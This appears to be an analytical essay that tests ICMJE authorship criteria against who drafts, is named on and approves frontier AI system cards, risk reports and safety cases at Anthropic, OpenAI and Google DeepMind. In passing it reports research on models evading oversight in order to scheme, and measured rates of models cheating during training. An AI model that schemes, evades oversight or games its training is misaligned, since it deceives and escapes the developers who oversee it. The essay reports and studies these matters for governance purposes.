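# ICMJE authorship criteria and named sign-off on frontier AI system cards and safety cases

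## The four authorship criteria and the documents they are set against

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) recommends four criteria for deciding who counts as an author of a research article. A person must meet all four, and the last is agreeing to be accountable for the whole work, including the parts that other people did. Companies that develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, publish documents that somewhat resemble research articles. These documents report tests, interpret the results and reach conclusions about safety, and they take many specialists to produce. Responsibility for them is less settled than it is for an article. The byline may carry only the company's name, or a very long list of people, while a few executives decide whether to approve the text.

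### The text of the criteria

The current wording is in ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*. An author is someone who has:

1. made a substantial contribution to conceiving or designing the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data; and
2. drafted the work, or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content; and
3. given final approval to the version that the journal will publish; and
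4. agreed to be "accountable for all aspects of the work", in the sense of ensuring that any question about the accuracy or integrity of any part receives a proper investigation and a resolution.

ICMJE joins its four authorship criteria with a capitalized "and". The byline should list everyone who meets all four and no one else. A person who designed a trial but never read the manuscript is therefore not an author, and neither is a person who only approved the final text and agreed to answer for it. People who meet three criteria or fewer belong in the acknowledgments, with a note of what they did.

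Because an author must meet all four criteria, a senior researcher could keep a junior colleague off the byline by never showing them a draft, which would make the colleague fail criteria 2 and 3. ICMJE rules this out by giving everyone who meets criterion 1 the right to take part in reviewing, drafting and approving the manuscript. No matching provision lets someone who approves a manuscript claim to have contributed to the study.

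After the list, ICMJE adds two expectations. An author should be able to say which co-authors are responsible for which other parts of the work, and should have confidence in the integrity of those co-authors' contributions. Neither expectation requires mastery of every technique in the paper. ICMJE gives the example of a clinician who helped design a study and cared for its patients. The clinician need not be able to run the statistical analysis, but should have full confidence in the biostatisticians who ran it, and must agree to see that questions about it get resolved. ICMJE does not list these expectations among the criteria or say whether someone who falls short of them still qualifies as an author.

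### How accountability became a criterion

The committee first published its requirements for manuscripts in 1979, to standardise how authors prepare papers. It added criteria for authorship in 1985. *Is It Time for a New Approach to Authorship?* (Leash, 1997) gives two motives for the criteria. Editors had noticed that lists of authors were growing, and they hoped to end gift authorship, the practice of naming as author a colleague who had done little or nothing. The matter had become urgent because two medical researchers in the United States, John Darsee and Robert Slutsky, had published many fraudulent papers with the help of gift authorship. Some co-authors who had gladly taken credit for the papers disowned them when questions arose.

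By 1993 the list had three conditions, roughly the present criteria 1 to 3. The committee dealt with responsibility in a separate sentence, which said roughly that each author should have participated enough to take public responsibility for the content. In May 2000 it loosened that sentence so that each author had to take public responsibility only for "appropriate portions of the content", while one or more authors took responsibility for the integrity of the whole. Research had become so specialised that it was hard to see how every author could answer for everything.

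In August 2013 the committee reversed direction and made accountability a criterion in its own right, applying it to every author and every aspect of the work. ICMJE (2013), a notice titled *The New ICMJE Recommendations*, explained that authors facing inquiries about misconduct had denied responsibility with replies like "I didn't participate in that part of the study", and had told the inquirer to ask someone else. *Authorship*, a reflection from a network of journal editors, gives the same history and adds that some authors had been unable to respond, while others had refused. The committee answered that any problem with a paper is, for each of its authors, "by definition, his or her problem".

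In the same notice ICMJE conceded that most authors cannot take a direct part in every aspect of a study. It therefore intended criterion 4, from the start, for people who had done a substantial part of the work but not all of it. This makes the criterion relevant to documents that specialists write and executives approve, although the notice does not address people who had done none of the work.

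In the 2013 text, criterion 2 required drafting the work or "revising" it critically. The committee has since replaced "revising" with "reviewing", which a person can do by commenting on a draft without changing it. The latest edition dates from January 2026, and ICMJE's *Recommendations* page still gave that date in late August. ICMJE (2026) announced no changes to the four criteria in this edition. The changes it did announce include a section on the use of AI in publishing and a provision that all authors should be able to review the data behind the results. ICMJE had already barred chatbots from authorship on the ground that they cannot be responsible for a work.

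### A question of fit

The ICMJE criteria do not bind AI developers, so a developer that publishes a safety document with no named author has not violated them. ICMJE intends its recommendations mainly for people who might submit papers to its member journals. Many other journals follow them voluntarily, but ICMJE's *Who Should Use the Recommendations?* states that the committee "has no authority to monitor or enforce" that use. In April 2025 ICMJE gave up its list of journals claiming to follow the recommendations, because it had learned that many of them did not and that it could not verify the claims. The relevant question is whether conditions that editors worked out for clinical trials identify anyone at an AI company, and whether those people are the ones who should answer for the document.

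Other definitions of authorship could also serve for this comparison. *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities*, guidance from the Council of Science Editors, reports growing concern that the four ICMJE criteria do not suit every discipline. It considers a formula by McNutt and colleagues more practical. ICMJE requires an author both to contribute to the design or the data and to help draft the text, while the McNutt formula requires only one of these, along with approval and accountability. The guidance also cites the Committee on Publication Ethics, an association of more than 12,000 journals, for the minimum common to all definitions: a substantial contribution, and accountability for the work done and its presentation. The definitions differ over how much an author must have done, but all require a real contribution, so changing the definition would not by itself make someone who only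 approved a document its author. ICMJE's version is useful because it lists contribution, approval and accountability as separate conditions, and one can check each against a person's role.

### System cards, risk reports and safety cases

A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its evaluations, safeguards and known risks. Evaluations test what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, claims, for example, that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not functionally replace the rare experts on whom a novel weapon depends. Anthropic holds this judgment "with some uncertainty". Anyone answering for it would have to know, or know whom to ask, what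 the tests involved and how hard the testers had tried to elicit the capability. Some of the evidence in the card comes from outside Anthropic. On the automation of AI research, the company cites consistent findings from METR, an external evaluator.

A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer assesses the overall risk of its models. Anthropic began requiring such reports in February 2026, in the third version of its policy on catastrophic risks. Earlier that month it had published a narrower report on the risk of sabotage by a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a risk report appears every three to six months, whether or not there is a new model, and covers all the company's publicly deployed models and some that only its staff use. Anthropic acknowledges that much of the content overlaps with system cards. The main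 addition is an overall judgment of the risk that remains after safeguards, with an explanation of whether the benefits justify it. The September system card repeats one such judgment, which Anthropic had discussed in its August 2026 risk report: the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developer did not intend, is now "low rather than very low". The reason was greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. This judgment rests on a large and mixed body of evidence and can hardly be rerun like a measurement, and it is not obvious which contributor, if any, is its author.

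Safety cases predate frontier AI and come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett, Koessler and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which it will operate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a stricter requirement from the older industries, that the case be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a safety case may cover training as well as deployment, and it consists of a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. Unlike a system card, which can list results and leave much of the inference to the reader, a safety case must include an argument for why the results support the conclusion. AISI's *Safety case template for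 'inability' arguments*, for example, concerns the claim that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities.

Safety cases for frontier models are still at an early stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them "an aspirational north star", but also says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by reward) continues.

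### Contributing, approving and answering for

A name on a document can mean any of three things. The person may have contributed to it, for example by running an evaluation or writing a chapter. They may have approved it, which requires authority and perhaps a few hours of reading. Or they may have agreed to be accountable for it, which means responding when somebody questions the content and making sure the question is resolved.

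In journals, a place on the byline stands for contributing to the work (criteria 1 and 2), approving it (criterion 3) and answering for it (criterion 4). Even in medicine, people who are not on the byline can do one of these without the others. Someone who only collected data, for example, has contributed without approving anything. Readers may still take that person's name in the acknowledgments as an endorsement, so ICMJE advises editors to require written permission from everyone acknowledged. The corresponding author, who handles communication with the journal, has a more definite duty to answer for the work than the other authors, and should remain available after publication to respond to critiques.

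At an AI developer, different people can perform these acts from the start. Under Anthropic's procedure for risk reports, internal subject matter experts assess the risks and draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for implementing the policy, then review and approve the report and decide whether the assessment is adequate. This kind of approval is called sign-off, meaning a recorded decision by an identified person or office to approve a document or the release it supports. The signatory is the person who gives sign-off, whether or not they wrote any of the text. The procedure specifies who contributes and who approves, but it does not assign anyone to answer a reader who later disputes a figure.

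Answering for a document also differs from vouching for it and from being liable for it. Vouching means asserting, on adequate grounds of one's own, that the content is correct. Someone who isn't competent to judge a test can't vouch for it, but can still have a duty to answer questions about it. Being liable means facing a penalty if the document proves false or negligent, and the law can impose that on someone who never agreed to answer for anything.

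One question is whether a signatory who neither wrote a system card, risk report or safety case nor ran any of its evaluations can meet criterion 4, which would mean agreeing to be accountable for all aspects of the document and being able to keep that agreement. Meeting it would not by itself make the signatory an author, because an author must meet all four criteria. An executive who fully met criterion 4 would still need to have made a substantial contribution to the work and to have drafted or critically reviewed the text. It is unclear how much of that a conscientious approver does while approving the document.

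## Bylines, contributor lists and approvals at frontier developers

Outsiders rarely see how an AI developer writes or approves a safety document, but they can see the byline, any contributor list, and the company's published policy on who makes decisions. The names are hard to match to the policies, because most of the people named worked on the model or its evaluations, while the policies on approval refer to offices and committees.

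### Corporate bylines

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, 2026, has a corporate byline, which credits the organisation and no individual. The title page gives the model's name, the date and the company's web address. The five-page table of contents has no entry for authors, contributors or approvers, but it does have one for "Claude's review of this assessment", in the alignment chapter.

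Anthropic states its conclusions in the first person plural, which does not identify who made a particular judgment. On automated evaluations relating to chemical and biological weapons, Opus 5 performed about as well as another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, and slightly better on some of them. Anthropic had further evidence that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model in this field, and relied on it in concluding that Opus 5 did not cross the threshold for help with novel weapons. Someone had to decide how much weight to give this evidence against the automated scores. An expert could disagree with that decision without disputing any test result, but would not know whom to contact about it. Anthropic refers readers of the card to its Support page, whereas a journal article would give a corresponding author's address.

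In the Opus 5 system card, organisations are easier to identify than people. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, and AISI's tests have separate headings in the chapters on cybersecurity and alignment. The card also identifies the subsidiary that provides Anthropic's models in the European Economic Area.

OpenAI's recent system cards open in much the same way, without naming individual authors. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, goes straight from the publication date and title to the introduction. The title page of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, has the company's name, the title and the date. Its headings also identify outside evaluators, AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The web edition of the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, has a publication date above the title and no author line.

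ICMJE lets a large group publish in a medical journal under a group name, but the corresponding author must identify the members who can take credit and responsibility as authors. A developer that publishes under a corporate byline has no obligation to identify these individuals.

There is still a case for corporate bylines. The company decides whether to release the model, holds the data behind the card, and will usually still exist after the people who ran the evaluations have moved on. It is also best placed to correct the card if it turns out to be wrong. The drawback is that only particular people can explain why a test took the form it did, or why a borderline result fell on one side of a threshold, and a corporate byline leaves outsiders dependent on the company to find them.

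### The contributor list for GPT-4o

OpenAI has credited individuals before. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) also has the company's name on the first page, with a footnote that gives the citation as "OpenAI (2024)" and points to "full authorship contribution statements" at the end. The title page of the GPT-6 Astra card has no such footnote.

The statements at the end of OpenAI's GPT-4o card list hundreds of people by role. The people who built the language model come first, with separate leads for areas such as pre-training data, the tokenizer (which splits text into units for the model) and long context. Other groups cover images and audio, computing systems, safety, and the launch. The "Additional Contributions" section includes seven people under legal, 19 under communications and marketing, and 13 under go-to-market work, pricing and finance.

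Most of these people worked on the model or on selling it, and OpenAI does not claim that they worked on the card. For the card there is a separate group, "System Card Contributions", with 55 names in alphabetical order. Comparing it with the other groups gives some idea of who these people were:

- 23 of the 55 also appear under "Preparedness, Safety, Policy", including the leads for preparedness (OpenAI's term for work on severe risks), for audio safety and for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.
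- Two of the seven people under legal are in the group, and so are two of the 19 under communications and marketing.
- Nobody from the go-to-market, pricing and finance group is in it.

Of the 45 people OpenAI credits under "Preparedness, Safety, Policy", 22 are missing from the system card group, including the overall safety lead. Either they did not work on the card, or OpenAI counted their work only as a contribution to the model. In the second case, OpenAI left some of the people who produced the card's evidence out of the system card group.

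OpenAI does not say what each of the 55 people did. One may have designed an evaluation and written the chapter on it, while another read a draft for legal problems, and both would get the same credit. OpenAI also does not call them authors. The only group with "authorship" in its title is the one for the launch blog post. The heading over the whole list is "Authorship, credit attribution, and acknowledgments", so whether the list contains any honorary authors depends on whether a reader takes a given name to be there for authorship, credit or acknowledgment.

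OpenAI lists its senior executives in another group, "Additional Leadership", which has 24 people, including Sam Altman, its chief executive. Only one of the 24, Lilian Weng, is also in the system card group. Some of the others may have read the card closely or approved the release, but the listing doesn't record either. The person with final authority over the release is probably among the many people named in the document, but the reader can't tell who approved what.

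After the list, OpenAI thanks every employee it has not mentioned, including those in recruiting and human resources, because "everyone at OpenAI has contributed" to the model. A credit that covers the whole company, even if accurate, does not help anyone find the person responsible for a particular claim.

OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red teamers and names many of them, along with three organisations, METR, Apollo Research and Virtue AI. It says that taking part in red-teaming is not an endorsement of its deployment plans or policies. ICMJE's advice on acknowledgments also guards against readers inferring endorsement. OpenAI makes no similar statement about its own staff, so it is unclear whether the 55 contributors endorsed the card's conclusions or only supplied parts of it.

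### The author list of Gemini 2.5

Google instead listed 3,295 authors on *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models. The initials of the first 43 spell "Gemini models can think and get back to you in a flash". The report partly serves as a system card, because it covers safety as well as performance and includes evaluations for dangerous capabilities.

The message is a harmless joke, but it makes the author order less useful to readers. In most of medicine and computer science, the first author is the one who did the most work, so a person with a question about the paper would start there. In the Gemini report, the spelling of people's names determines the first 43 places, so their order is almost certainly not also a ranking by contribution.

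Length alone does not put the Gemini report's author list outside normal scientific practice. A 2015 particle physics paper on the mass of the Higgs boson, from two collaborations at CERN, had a longer list, with more than 5,000 authors. But with so many names, it is hard to see how an author could meet ICMJE's expectation of knowing which co-authors are responsible for which parts. A specialist in data centres and a specialist in biological risk may both be authors of the Gemini report and never have met. The GPT-4o card also names many people, but it separates those credited with the card from those who worked on other things.

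### Small groups of named authors

Some safety arguments from developers do have a short byline. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, has nine authors. It sets out part of a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. Phuong and colleagues built five evaluations of whether a model can reason about oversight and get around it, and eleven of whether it can reason about itself and its situation. They argue that a model needs these abilities to scheme successfully, so a model that fails the evaluations is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming in real use. They tested the frontier models of the time and found no concerning level of either ability.

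A critic who thinks that a model could fail all sixteen evaluations and still be dangerous can raise this with the nine people who proposed the inference, who presumably understand why they thought it sound. Critics can do the same with work from outside the developers, such as the account of safety cases by Buhl and colleagues.

However, these are research papers. Phuong and colleagues show how a safety case of this type could work, but being named on the paper does not make them the people who decide whether a given model is safe enough to release. Someone else in the company makes that decision and may rely on the paper without having contributed to it, so a short byline does not show who accepted the argument on the company's behalf.

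### How Anthropic approves a risk report

The best public evidence of who accepts a safety argument is in frontier safety policies, in which developers commit to keeping the risks of their models acceptable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a policy. METR found that three of the policies include an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has a fairly detailed procedure for the company's risk reports.

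Once its internal experts have drafted a report, Anthropic asks for comments from its staff, who should look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. It will usually ask trusted outsiders as well. The drafters may use the comments to improve the report, and Anthropic also sends the comments with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer for approval.

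This arrangement is sensible because an executive who reads only a finished report sees the case as its drafters want to present it. The attached comments also show where colleagues found the case weak, including any objections the drafters chose not to act on, so an executive who is not an expert has something to ask about.

The two approvers also decide how the report affects model development or deployment. The procedure has no step for a disagreement between them. Once they have approved the report, they promptly share it, their decision and the internal comments with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that selects some of the directors.

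There is one exception, which applies when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report too. A report that found a high risk and defended it on other grounds, such as the benefits of the models, would not need their approval. The special treatment is understandable, because any developer in a race could use this argument to excuse almost anything.

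The Responsible Scaling Officer has a good deal of power. Besides implementing the policy and co-approving the risk reports, the officer proposes changes to the policy, makes judgment calls about what it means, and approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models. The officer can also receive complaints from staff that Anthropic has not complied with the policy. Anthropic has anticipated the conflict of interest this creates by giving staff more than one person to complain to and allowing complaints about the officer to go to a member of the board.

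Other people see the report without approving it. Anthropic has committed to sharing the final, unredacted version with at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version left out something important. External review is required only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. The Trust can request a review in other cases. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, which asks them to publish their findings, including any disagreement with its key claims. Anthropic describes the practice as an experiment. About once a year, it will also commission a third party to check whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

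The policy assigns approval to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer by office, and does not require either to sign the report by name. Anyone can look up who was chief executive on a given date and, with somewhat more effort, who was Responsible Scaling Officer. But the reader has to infer from the policy that those people approved the report.

The procedure also applies to risk reports, not to system cards. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions, and a system card accompanies each release, so the officer has presumably approved the release that the card describes. The policy does not specify whether the officer or anyone else must approve the card's text.

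### OpenAI's route from evidence to decision

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two internal documents. A Capabilities Report assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability, and a Safeguards Report explains how OpenAI designed its protections and checked that they work. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a team of safety leaders from across the company. The group judges how much risk remains and can recommend deploying the model, evaluating it further or strengthening the protections.

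Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership then approves or rejects what the group recommends, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. An appendix defines leadership here as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, and allows the board to reverse a decision. One person therefore makes the decision, but a reader of a particular system card would not know whether that person was the chief executive or a delegate.

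Executives at both Anthropic and OpenAI give sign-off, but only Anthropic's sign-off applies to the text that outsiders rely on. Anthropic's executives approve the risk report itself, a version of which the public can then read. OpenAI's executives rule on a recommendation about a model and its safeguards, based on two reports that the group has reviewed. OpenAI's system card makes many of the same findings public, but the process described above does not include a step at which leadership approves the card, so an executive could follow it without reading the card.

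OpenAI wrote a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It assigns responsibility mainly to companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU, and the Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk, the framework's term for the most severe harms. OpenAI documents its assessment of each covered model in a Model Report. It also records its justification for accepting the risks and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might stop holding, which together are close to a safety case. The Safety Advisory Group and outside experts can inform the justification, but OpenAI does not specify which office writes or approves it.

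The framework is more specific about who may change it. It lists the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel among those who may propose updates. The legal department runs the process, and material changes go to the board committee and the Irish directors.

Parts of this structure were being revised or disputed in 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. A day earlier, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, had covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whoever is right, the dispute illustrates a weakness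 of approval by office. An office can change its duties, staff or place in the company while keeping its title, so a document that identifies only the office will not show which people approved it at the time.

In September 2026 OpenAI published early guidelines on what a safety case for frontier training should contain, and was working on a framework to codify them. The guidelines covered technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developer's intentions. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had added safety cases to its approval process and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A model can do harm while employees are using it, before any system card exists, and a review only at release would miss that harm.

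### Google DeepMind's councils

*From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, an essay on how developers present their safety work, outlines the process under Google DeepMind's policy, the Frontier Safety Framework. The process begins with early-warning evaluations, which are meant to detect a dangerous capability before a model fully has it. Google DeepMind then assesses the risk the model would pose without protections, applies mitigations, assesses the remaining risk, and decides whether to accept it. Safety cases are part of the last stages.

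The February 2025 version of the framework makes committees responsible for approval. When an evaluation shows that a model has reached an alert threshold, Google DeepMind draws up a response plan, which an appropriate governance body must review and approve. The framework's examples of such bodies are Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. If a model has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels, a governance body must also find the safety case adequate before general release.

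Of the three companies' procedures, Google DeepMind's most directly puts a safety case before a body with the power to reject it, but its decisions are also the hardest to trace to a person. Approval can be traced to two office-holders under Anthropic's policy and to one under OpenAI's, whereas the examples in Google DeepMind's framework leave open which council will act in a given case. Even a reader who knew the council would have to find out who its members were and which of them took part. A committee can be a better judge than an executive because it can bring together people who understand different parts of the evidence. But a decision in the council's name does not distinguish a member who had doubts and lost the vote from one who argued for approval.

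### Who drafts, who is named and who approves

| Developer and document | Who drafts | Who is named | Who approves | Is the approver's name on the document? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, risk reports | Internal subject matter experts | The policy requires no names | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Trust if marginal risk analysis plays a major role | The policy does not require it |
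| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 system card (2026) | Anthropic, as "we" | No individual on the title page or in the contents | Responsible Scaling Officer for relevant deployment decisions; the policy specifies nobody for the text | Not on the title page or in the contents |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o system card (2024) | 55 people under "System Card Contributions", roles not specified | The 55, and hundreds of others by role | Leadership, for the release | The chief executive appears under leadership, with no mention of approval |
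| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra system card (2026) | OpenAI | The company alone on the title page | Leadership, for the release, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group and with oversight by a board committee | Not on the title page |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 report (2025) | The authors, collectively | 3,295 authors | Governance councils, for response plans and safety cases | The author list does not record approval |

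## Contribution, drafting and final approval

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, is more than 200 pages long. It reports evaluations in seven areas, from biological weapons to the model's welfare, and few people can have worked on all of them. Working on only some areas does not rule a person out as an author, because Criterion 1 requires a substantial contribution to the work, not to every part of it.

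The table applies criteria 1 to 3 to seven typical contributors to a card of this kind. They are roles, not identified people, and each entry assumes the person did only what the role describes.

| Contributor | Criterion 1: contribution to design or data | Criterion 2: drafting or critical review | Criterion 3: final approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who ran a biology evaluation | Yes | Only if the engineer wrote up the results or reviewed a draft | Usually not |
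| External red teamer | Yes for someone who helped design or interpret the exercise; doubtful for someone who only supplied ratings | Usually not | Usually not |
| Writer of the alignment section | Yes, if the writer also interpreted the results | Yes | Perhaps for the section, less often for the whole card |
| Safety lead who set thresholds | Yes, if the thresholds shaped the tests | Only if the lead reviewed a draft | Only if the job includes it |
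| Editor | No | No | No |
| Chief executive who approved the release | Not through funding or general supervision | Only by commenting on the substance | Yes, if the approval covered the text as well as the release |
| AI model that ran or graded tests | Does work of this kind | Can do work of this kind | No, and ICMJE bars models from authorship in any case |

The writer of the alignment section comes closest to being an author. The engineer and the chief executive both fall short. The engineer produced evidence but may never have approved the text that describes it, and the chief executive approved the text or the release but may have had no part in producing the evidence.

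### Evaluators and the final text

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on two long virology tasks and counted a score above 0.80 as notable. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87. An engineer who ran these tasks and analysed the scores meets criterion 1, because they acquired data for the card.

The engineer would also know details about the scores that a write-up could easily get wrong. Several of the biology results came from an earlier version of the model without its harmlessness training, because a model that refuses dangerous requests can look less capable than it is. A draft that attributed those results to the final version would be wrong, and the person who ran the test is most likely to notice. Gray Swan, a company that tests how well models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they process, found a similar mistake in Anthropic's earlier cards, which had labelled some runs "without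 thinking" although the models had reasoned before they answered.

External contributors are harder to classify. Anthropic and a company called Frontier Design Group ran an exercise in which teams of biologists and language model experts had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The biologists were more like trial participants than investigators, and taking part in a trial does not make someone its author. Frontier Design Group, however, interpreted the results. It concluded that the model largely made up for the generalists' lack of specialist knowledge, though specialists kept a modest edge, and Anthropic adopted this interpretation in the card. People who interpret data meet criterion 1 even if they work for another company.

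Expert red teamers are a borderline case for authorship. Three chemistry experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 could help with a weapon. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a score of 0. With only three raters, each had a large effect on the evidence. But they scored against a rubric someone else had written, and it is debatable whether that is a substantial contribution. ICMJE leaves such questions to the people who did the work, ideally when they plan it, and sends unresolved disputes to the institution where the work took place. An AI developer is both the institution and the publisher, so a red teamer who objected to being left out would have to appeal to the company that made the decision.

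METR's work shows that an outside evaluator can meet all three criteria for its own part of a card. To assess whether Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research, METR (2026) used scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee, and ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. METR then drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit, and METR signed off on the final text in the card. METR (2026) followed the same procedure for Mythos 5.2 in November. In both cases METR interpreted the evidence, wrote the summary and approved it, but its sign-off did not cover Anthropic's conclusions about biology or alignment.

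ICMJE's rule that everyone who meets criterion 1 should have the chance to review, draft and approve the manuscript would extend something like this arrangement to the other evaluators. A developer that followed the rule would have to send them the final draft before release. This would take time when the company has little to spare, but evaluators could concentrate on the parts that use their results and catch errors that would otherwise be found later. One day after publishing its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation that had assessed the model's welfare. The change brought the account into line with the latest version of Eleos's report. The correction does not show whether Eleos had seen the earlier text, but a final check by Eleos would probably have caught the discrepancy.

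A researcher who cannot accept the final version of a journal article can refuse to be named as an author, and readers or editors may notice. An engineer working under a corporate byline does not have that option. The company could ask for the engineer's approval, fail to get it and publish anyway, and nobody outside would know. METR's approval means more than an employee's because the summary carries METR's name and METR also publishes it on its own website.

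### Supervision and funding

Under the ICMJE criteria, acquiring funding, general supervision of a research group and general administrative support do not by themselves earn authorship. Chief executives raise the money that pays for evaluations and ultimately supervise everyone who runs them, but the rule would exclude most chief executives, and many heads of department, from the byline of a system card.

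General supervision alone does not qualify someone for authorship. A research director who only tells a team to study biological risk has provided general supervision. If the director also decides that the team should compare the model with human specialists, and works out how, the director has helped to design the study. Rank does not affect whether someone qualifies, so a chief executive who did this would also meet criterion 1.

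A signatory might also meet the contribution criterion by interpreting data. For example, Anthropic changed its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Suppose the company's experts had proposed keeping "very low", and an executive read the reports of recent incidents and concluded that the evidence no longer supported it. That executive would have interpreted data on one of the most important points in the card. An executive who read the experts' case for "low" and found it convincing would only have approved someone else's interpretation. The signature would be the same in either case. ICMJE does not say where approving an interpretation becomes making one, but a reasonable test is whether the person reached the judgment from the evidence or accepted it from someone else.

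A signatory can meet criterion 3 more easily, provided that they approved the text and not only the release. Anthropic has partly addressed this difference. In the Mythos Preview card, it explained that when a card updates the analysis in a risk report, the update generally goes through the same internal processes as the report, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve. That would cover the card's conclusions about catastrophic risk, but not necessarily its chapters on topics such as political bias or coding ability.

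### Does sending back comments count as drafting?

A conscientious signatory will often return a draft with objections. Comments alone can satisfy criterion 2 if they concern important intellectual content, but not every comment from an executive does.

For example, a signatory might ask why one of the chemistry experts scored the model at 0 when two others found it about as useful as a specialist, and whether all three had tried the same things. These questions are critical review in ICMJE's sense, because answering them might require new analysis and could change how far readers should trust the result. Asking for a shorter summary or a less alarming word is closer to editing. ICMJE counts writing assistance, technical editing, language editing and proofreading as work for the acknowledgments, however long it takes.

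The timing of comments also matters. The contributions that ICMJE suggests for an acknowledgment include having "critically reviewed the study proposal". An executive who questioned the evaluation plan but never saw the results has therefore not reviewed the work that the public will read.

A signatory who sends back good comments can therefore meet criteria 2 and 3. If they don't also meet criterion 1, a journal would still put them in the acknowledgments, even if they read 200 pages carefully. A note of what they did would tell readers more about how the approver reached a decision than most system cards now do.

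### Does setting a threshold count as design?

Criterion 1 covers the conception or design of the work. Someone who decides how much danger is too much may have designed a large part of a safety evaluation, depending on the kind of threshold they set.

Some thresholds are specific to one test, such as the score of 0.80 on the virology tasks and the human expert average of 0.221 on a set of virology questions with images. Choosing these numbers is plainly part of the design, much like choosing which outcome a clinical trial will measure and how large an effect will count.

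Others belong to company policy, such as Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which depends on whether a model can replace rare experts. The person who wrote that definition might have had no part in testing Mythos 5.1. Regulators decide what a drug trial must show before they approve a drug, and nobody considers them its authors. But a policy threshold can shape the tests directly. The crop disease exercise compared teams of biologists with specialists because the policy's threshold is about replacing specialists. A safety lead who wrote the definition and then helped turn it into an exercise would meet criterion 1, but one who only wrote the policy probably would not.

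This analogy with regulators assumes that somebody fixed the threshold before seeing the results, but in practice the threshold may be less definite. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons but asked what higher number would have crossed it. He thinks these decisions are "ultimately a function of vibes", although most of them turn out well. If he is right, much of the safety lead's work is interpreting the results after they arrive, which also satisfies criterion 1.

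Anthropic gave two reasons for concluding that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold for automating research. One was that it had seen no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that was attributable to AI. Two months later, Mowshowitz reports, METR estimated that AI was accelerating research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Because that estimate is so close to 2, the people who chose a doubling as the test may have influenced the conclusion as much as the people who measured the acceleration.

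### Models that grade tests and review the card

AI models now do much of the work that would count towards criterion 1 if a person did it. For the September card, Anthropic used an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to check training episodes for cheating by Mythos 5.1. Opus 4.8 looked for attempts to obtain answers or hidden tests from outside the task, and judged whether training had rewarded them. On a large family of coding tasks, the rate of rewarded cheating was about 0.06%, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models.

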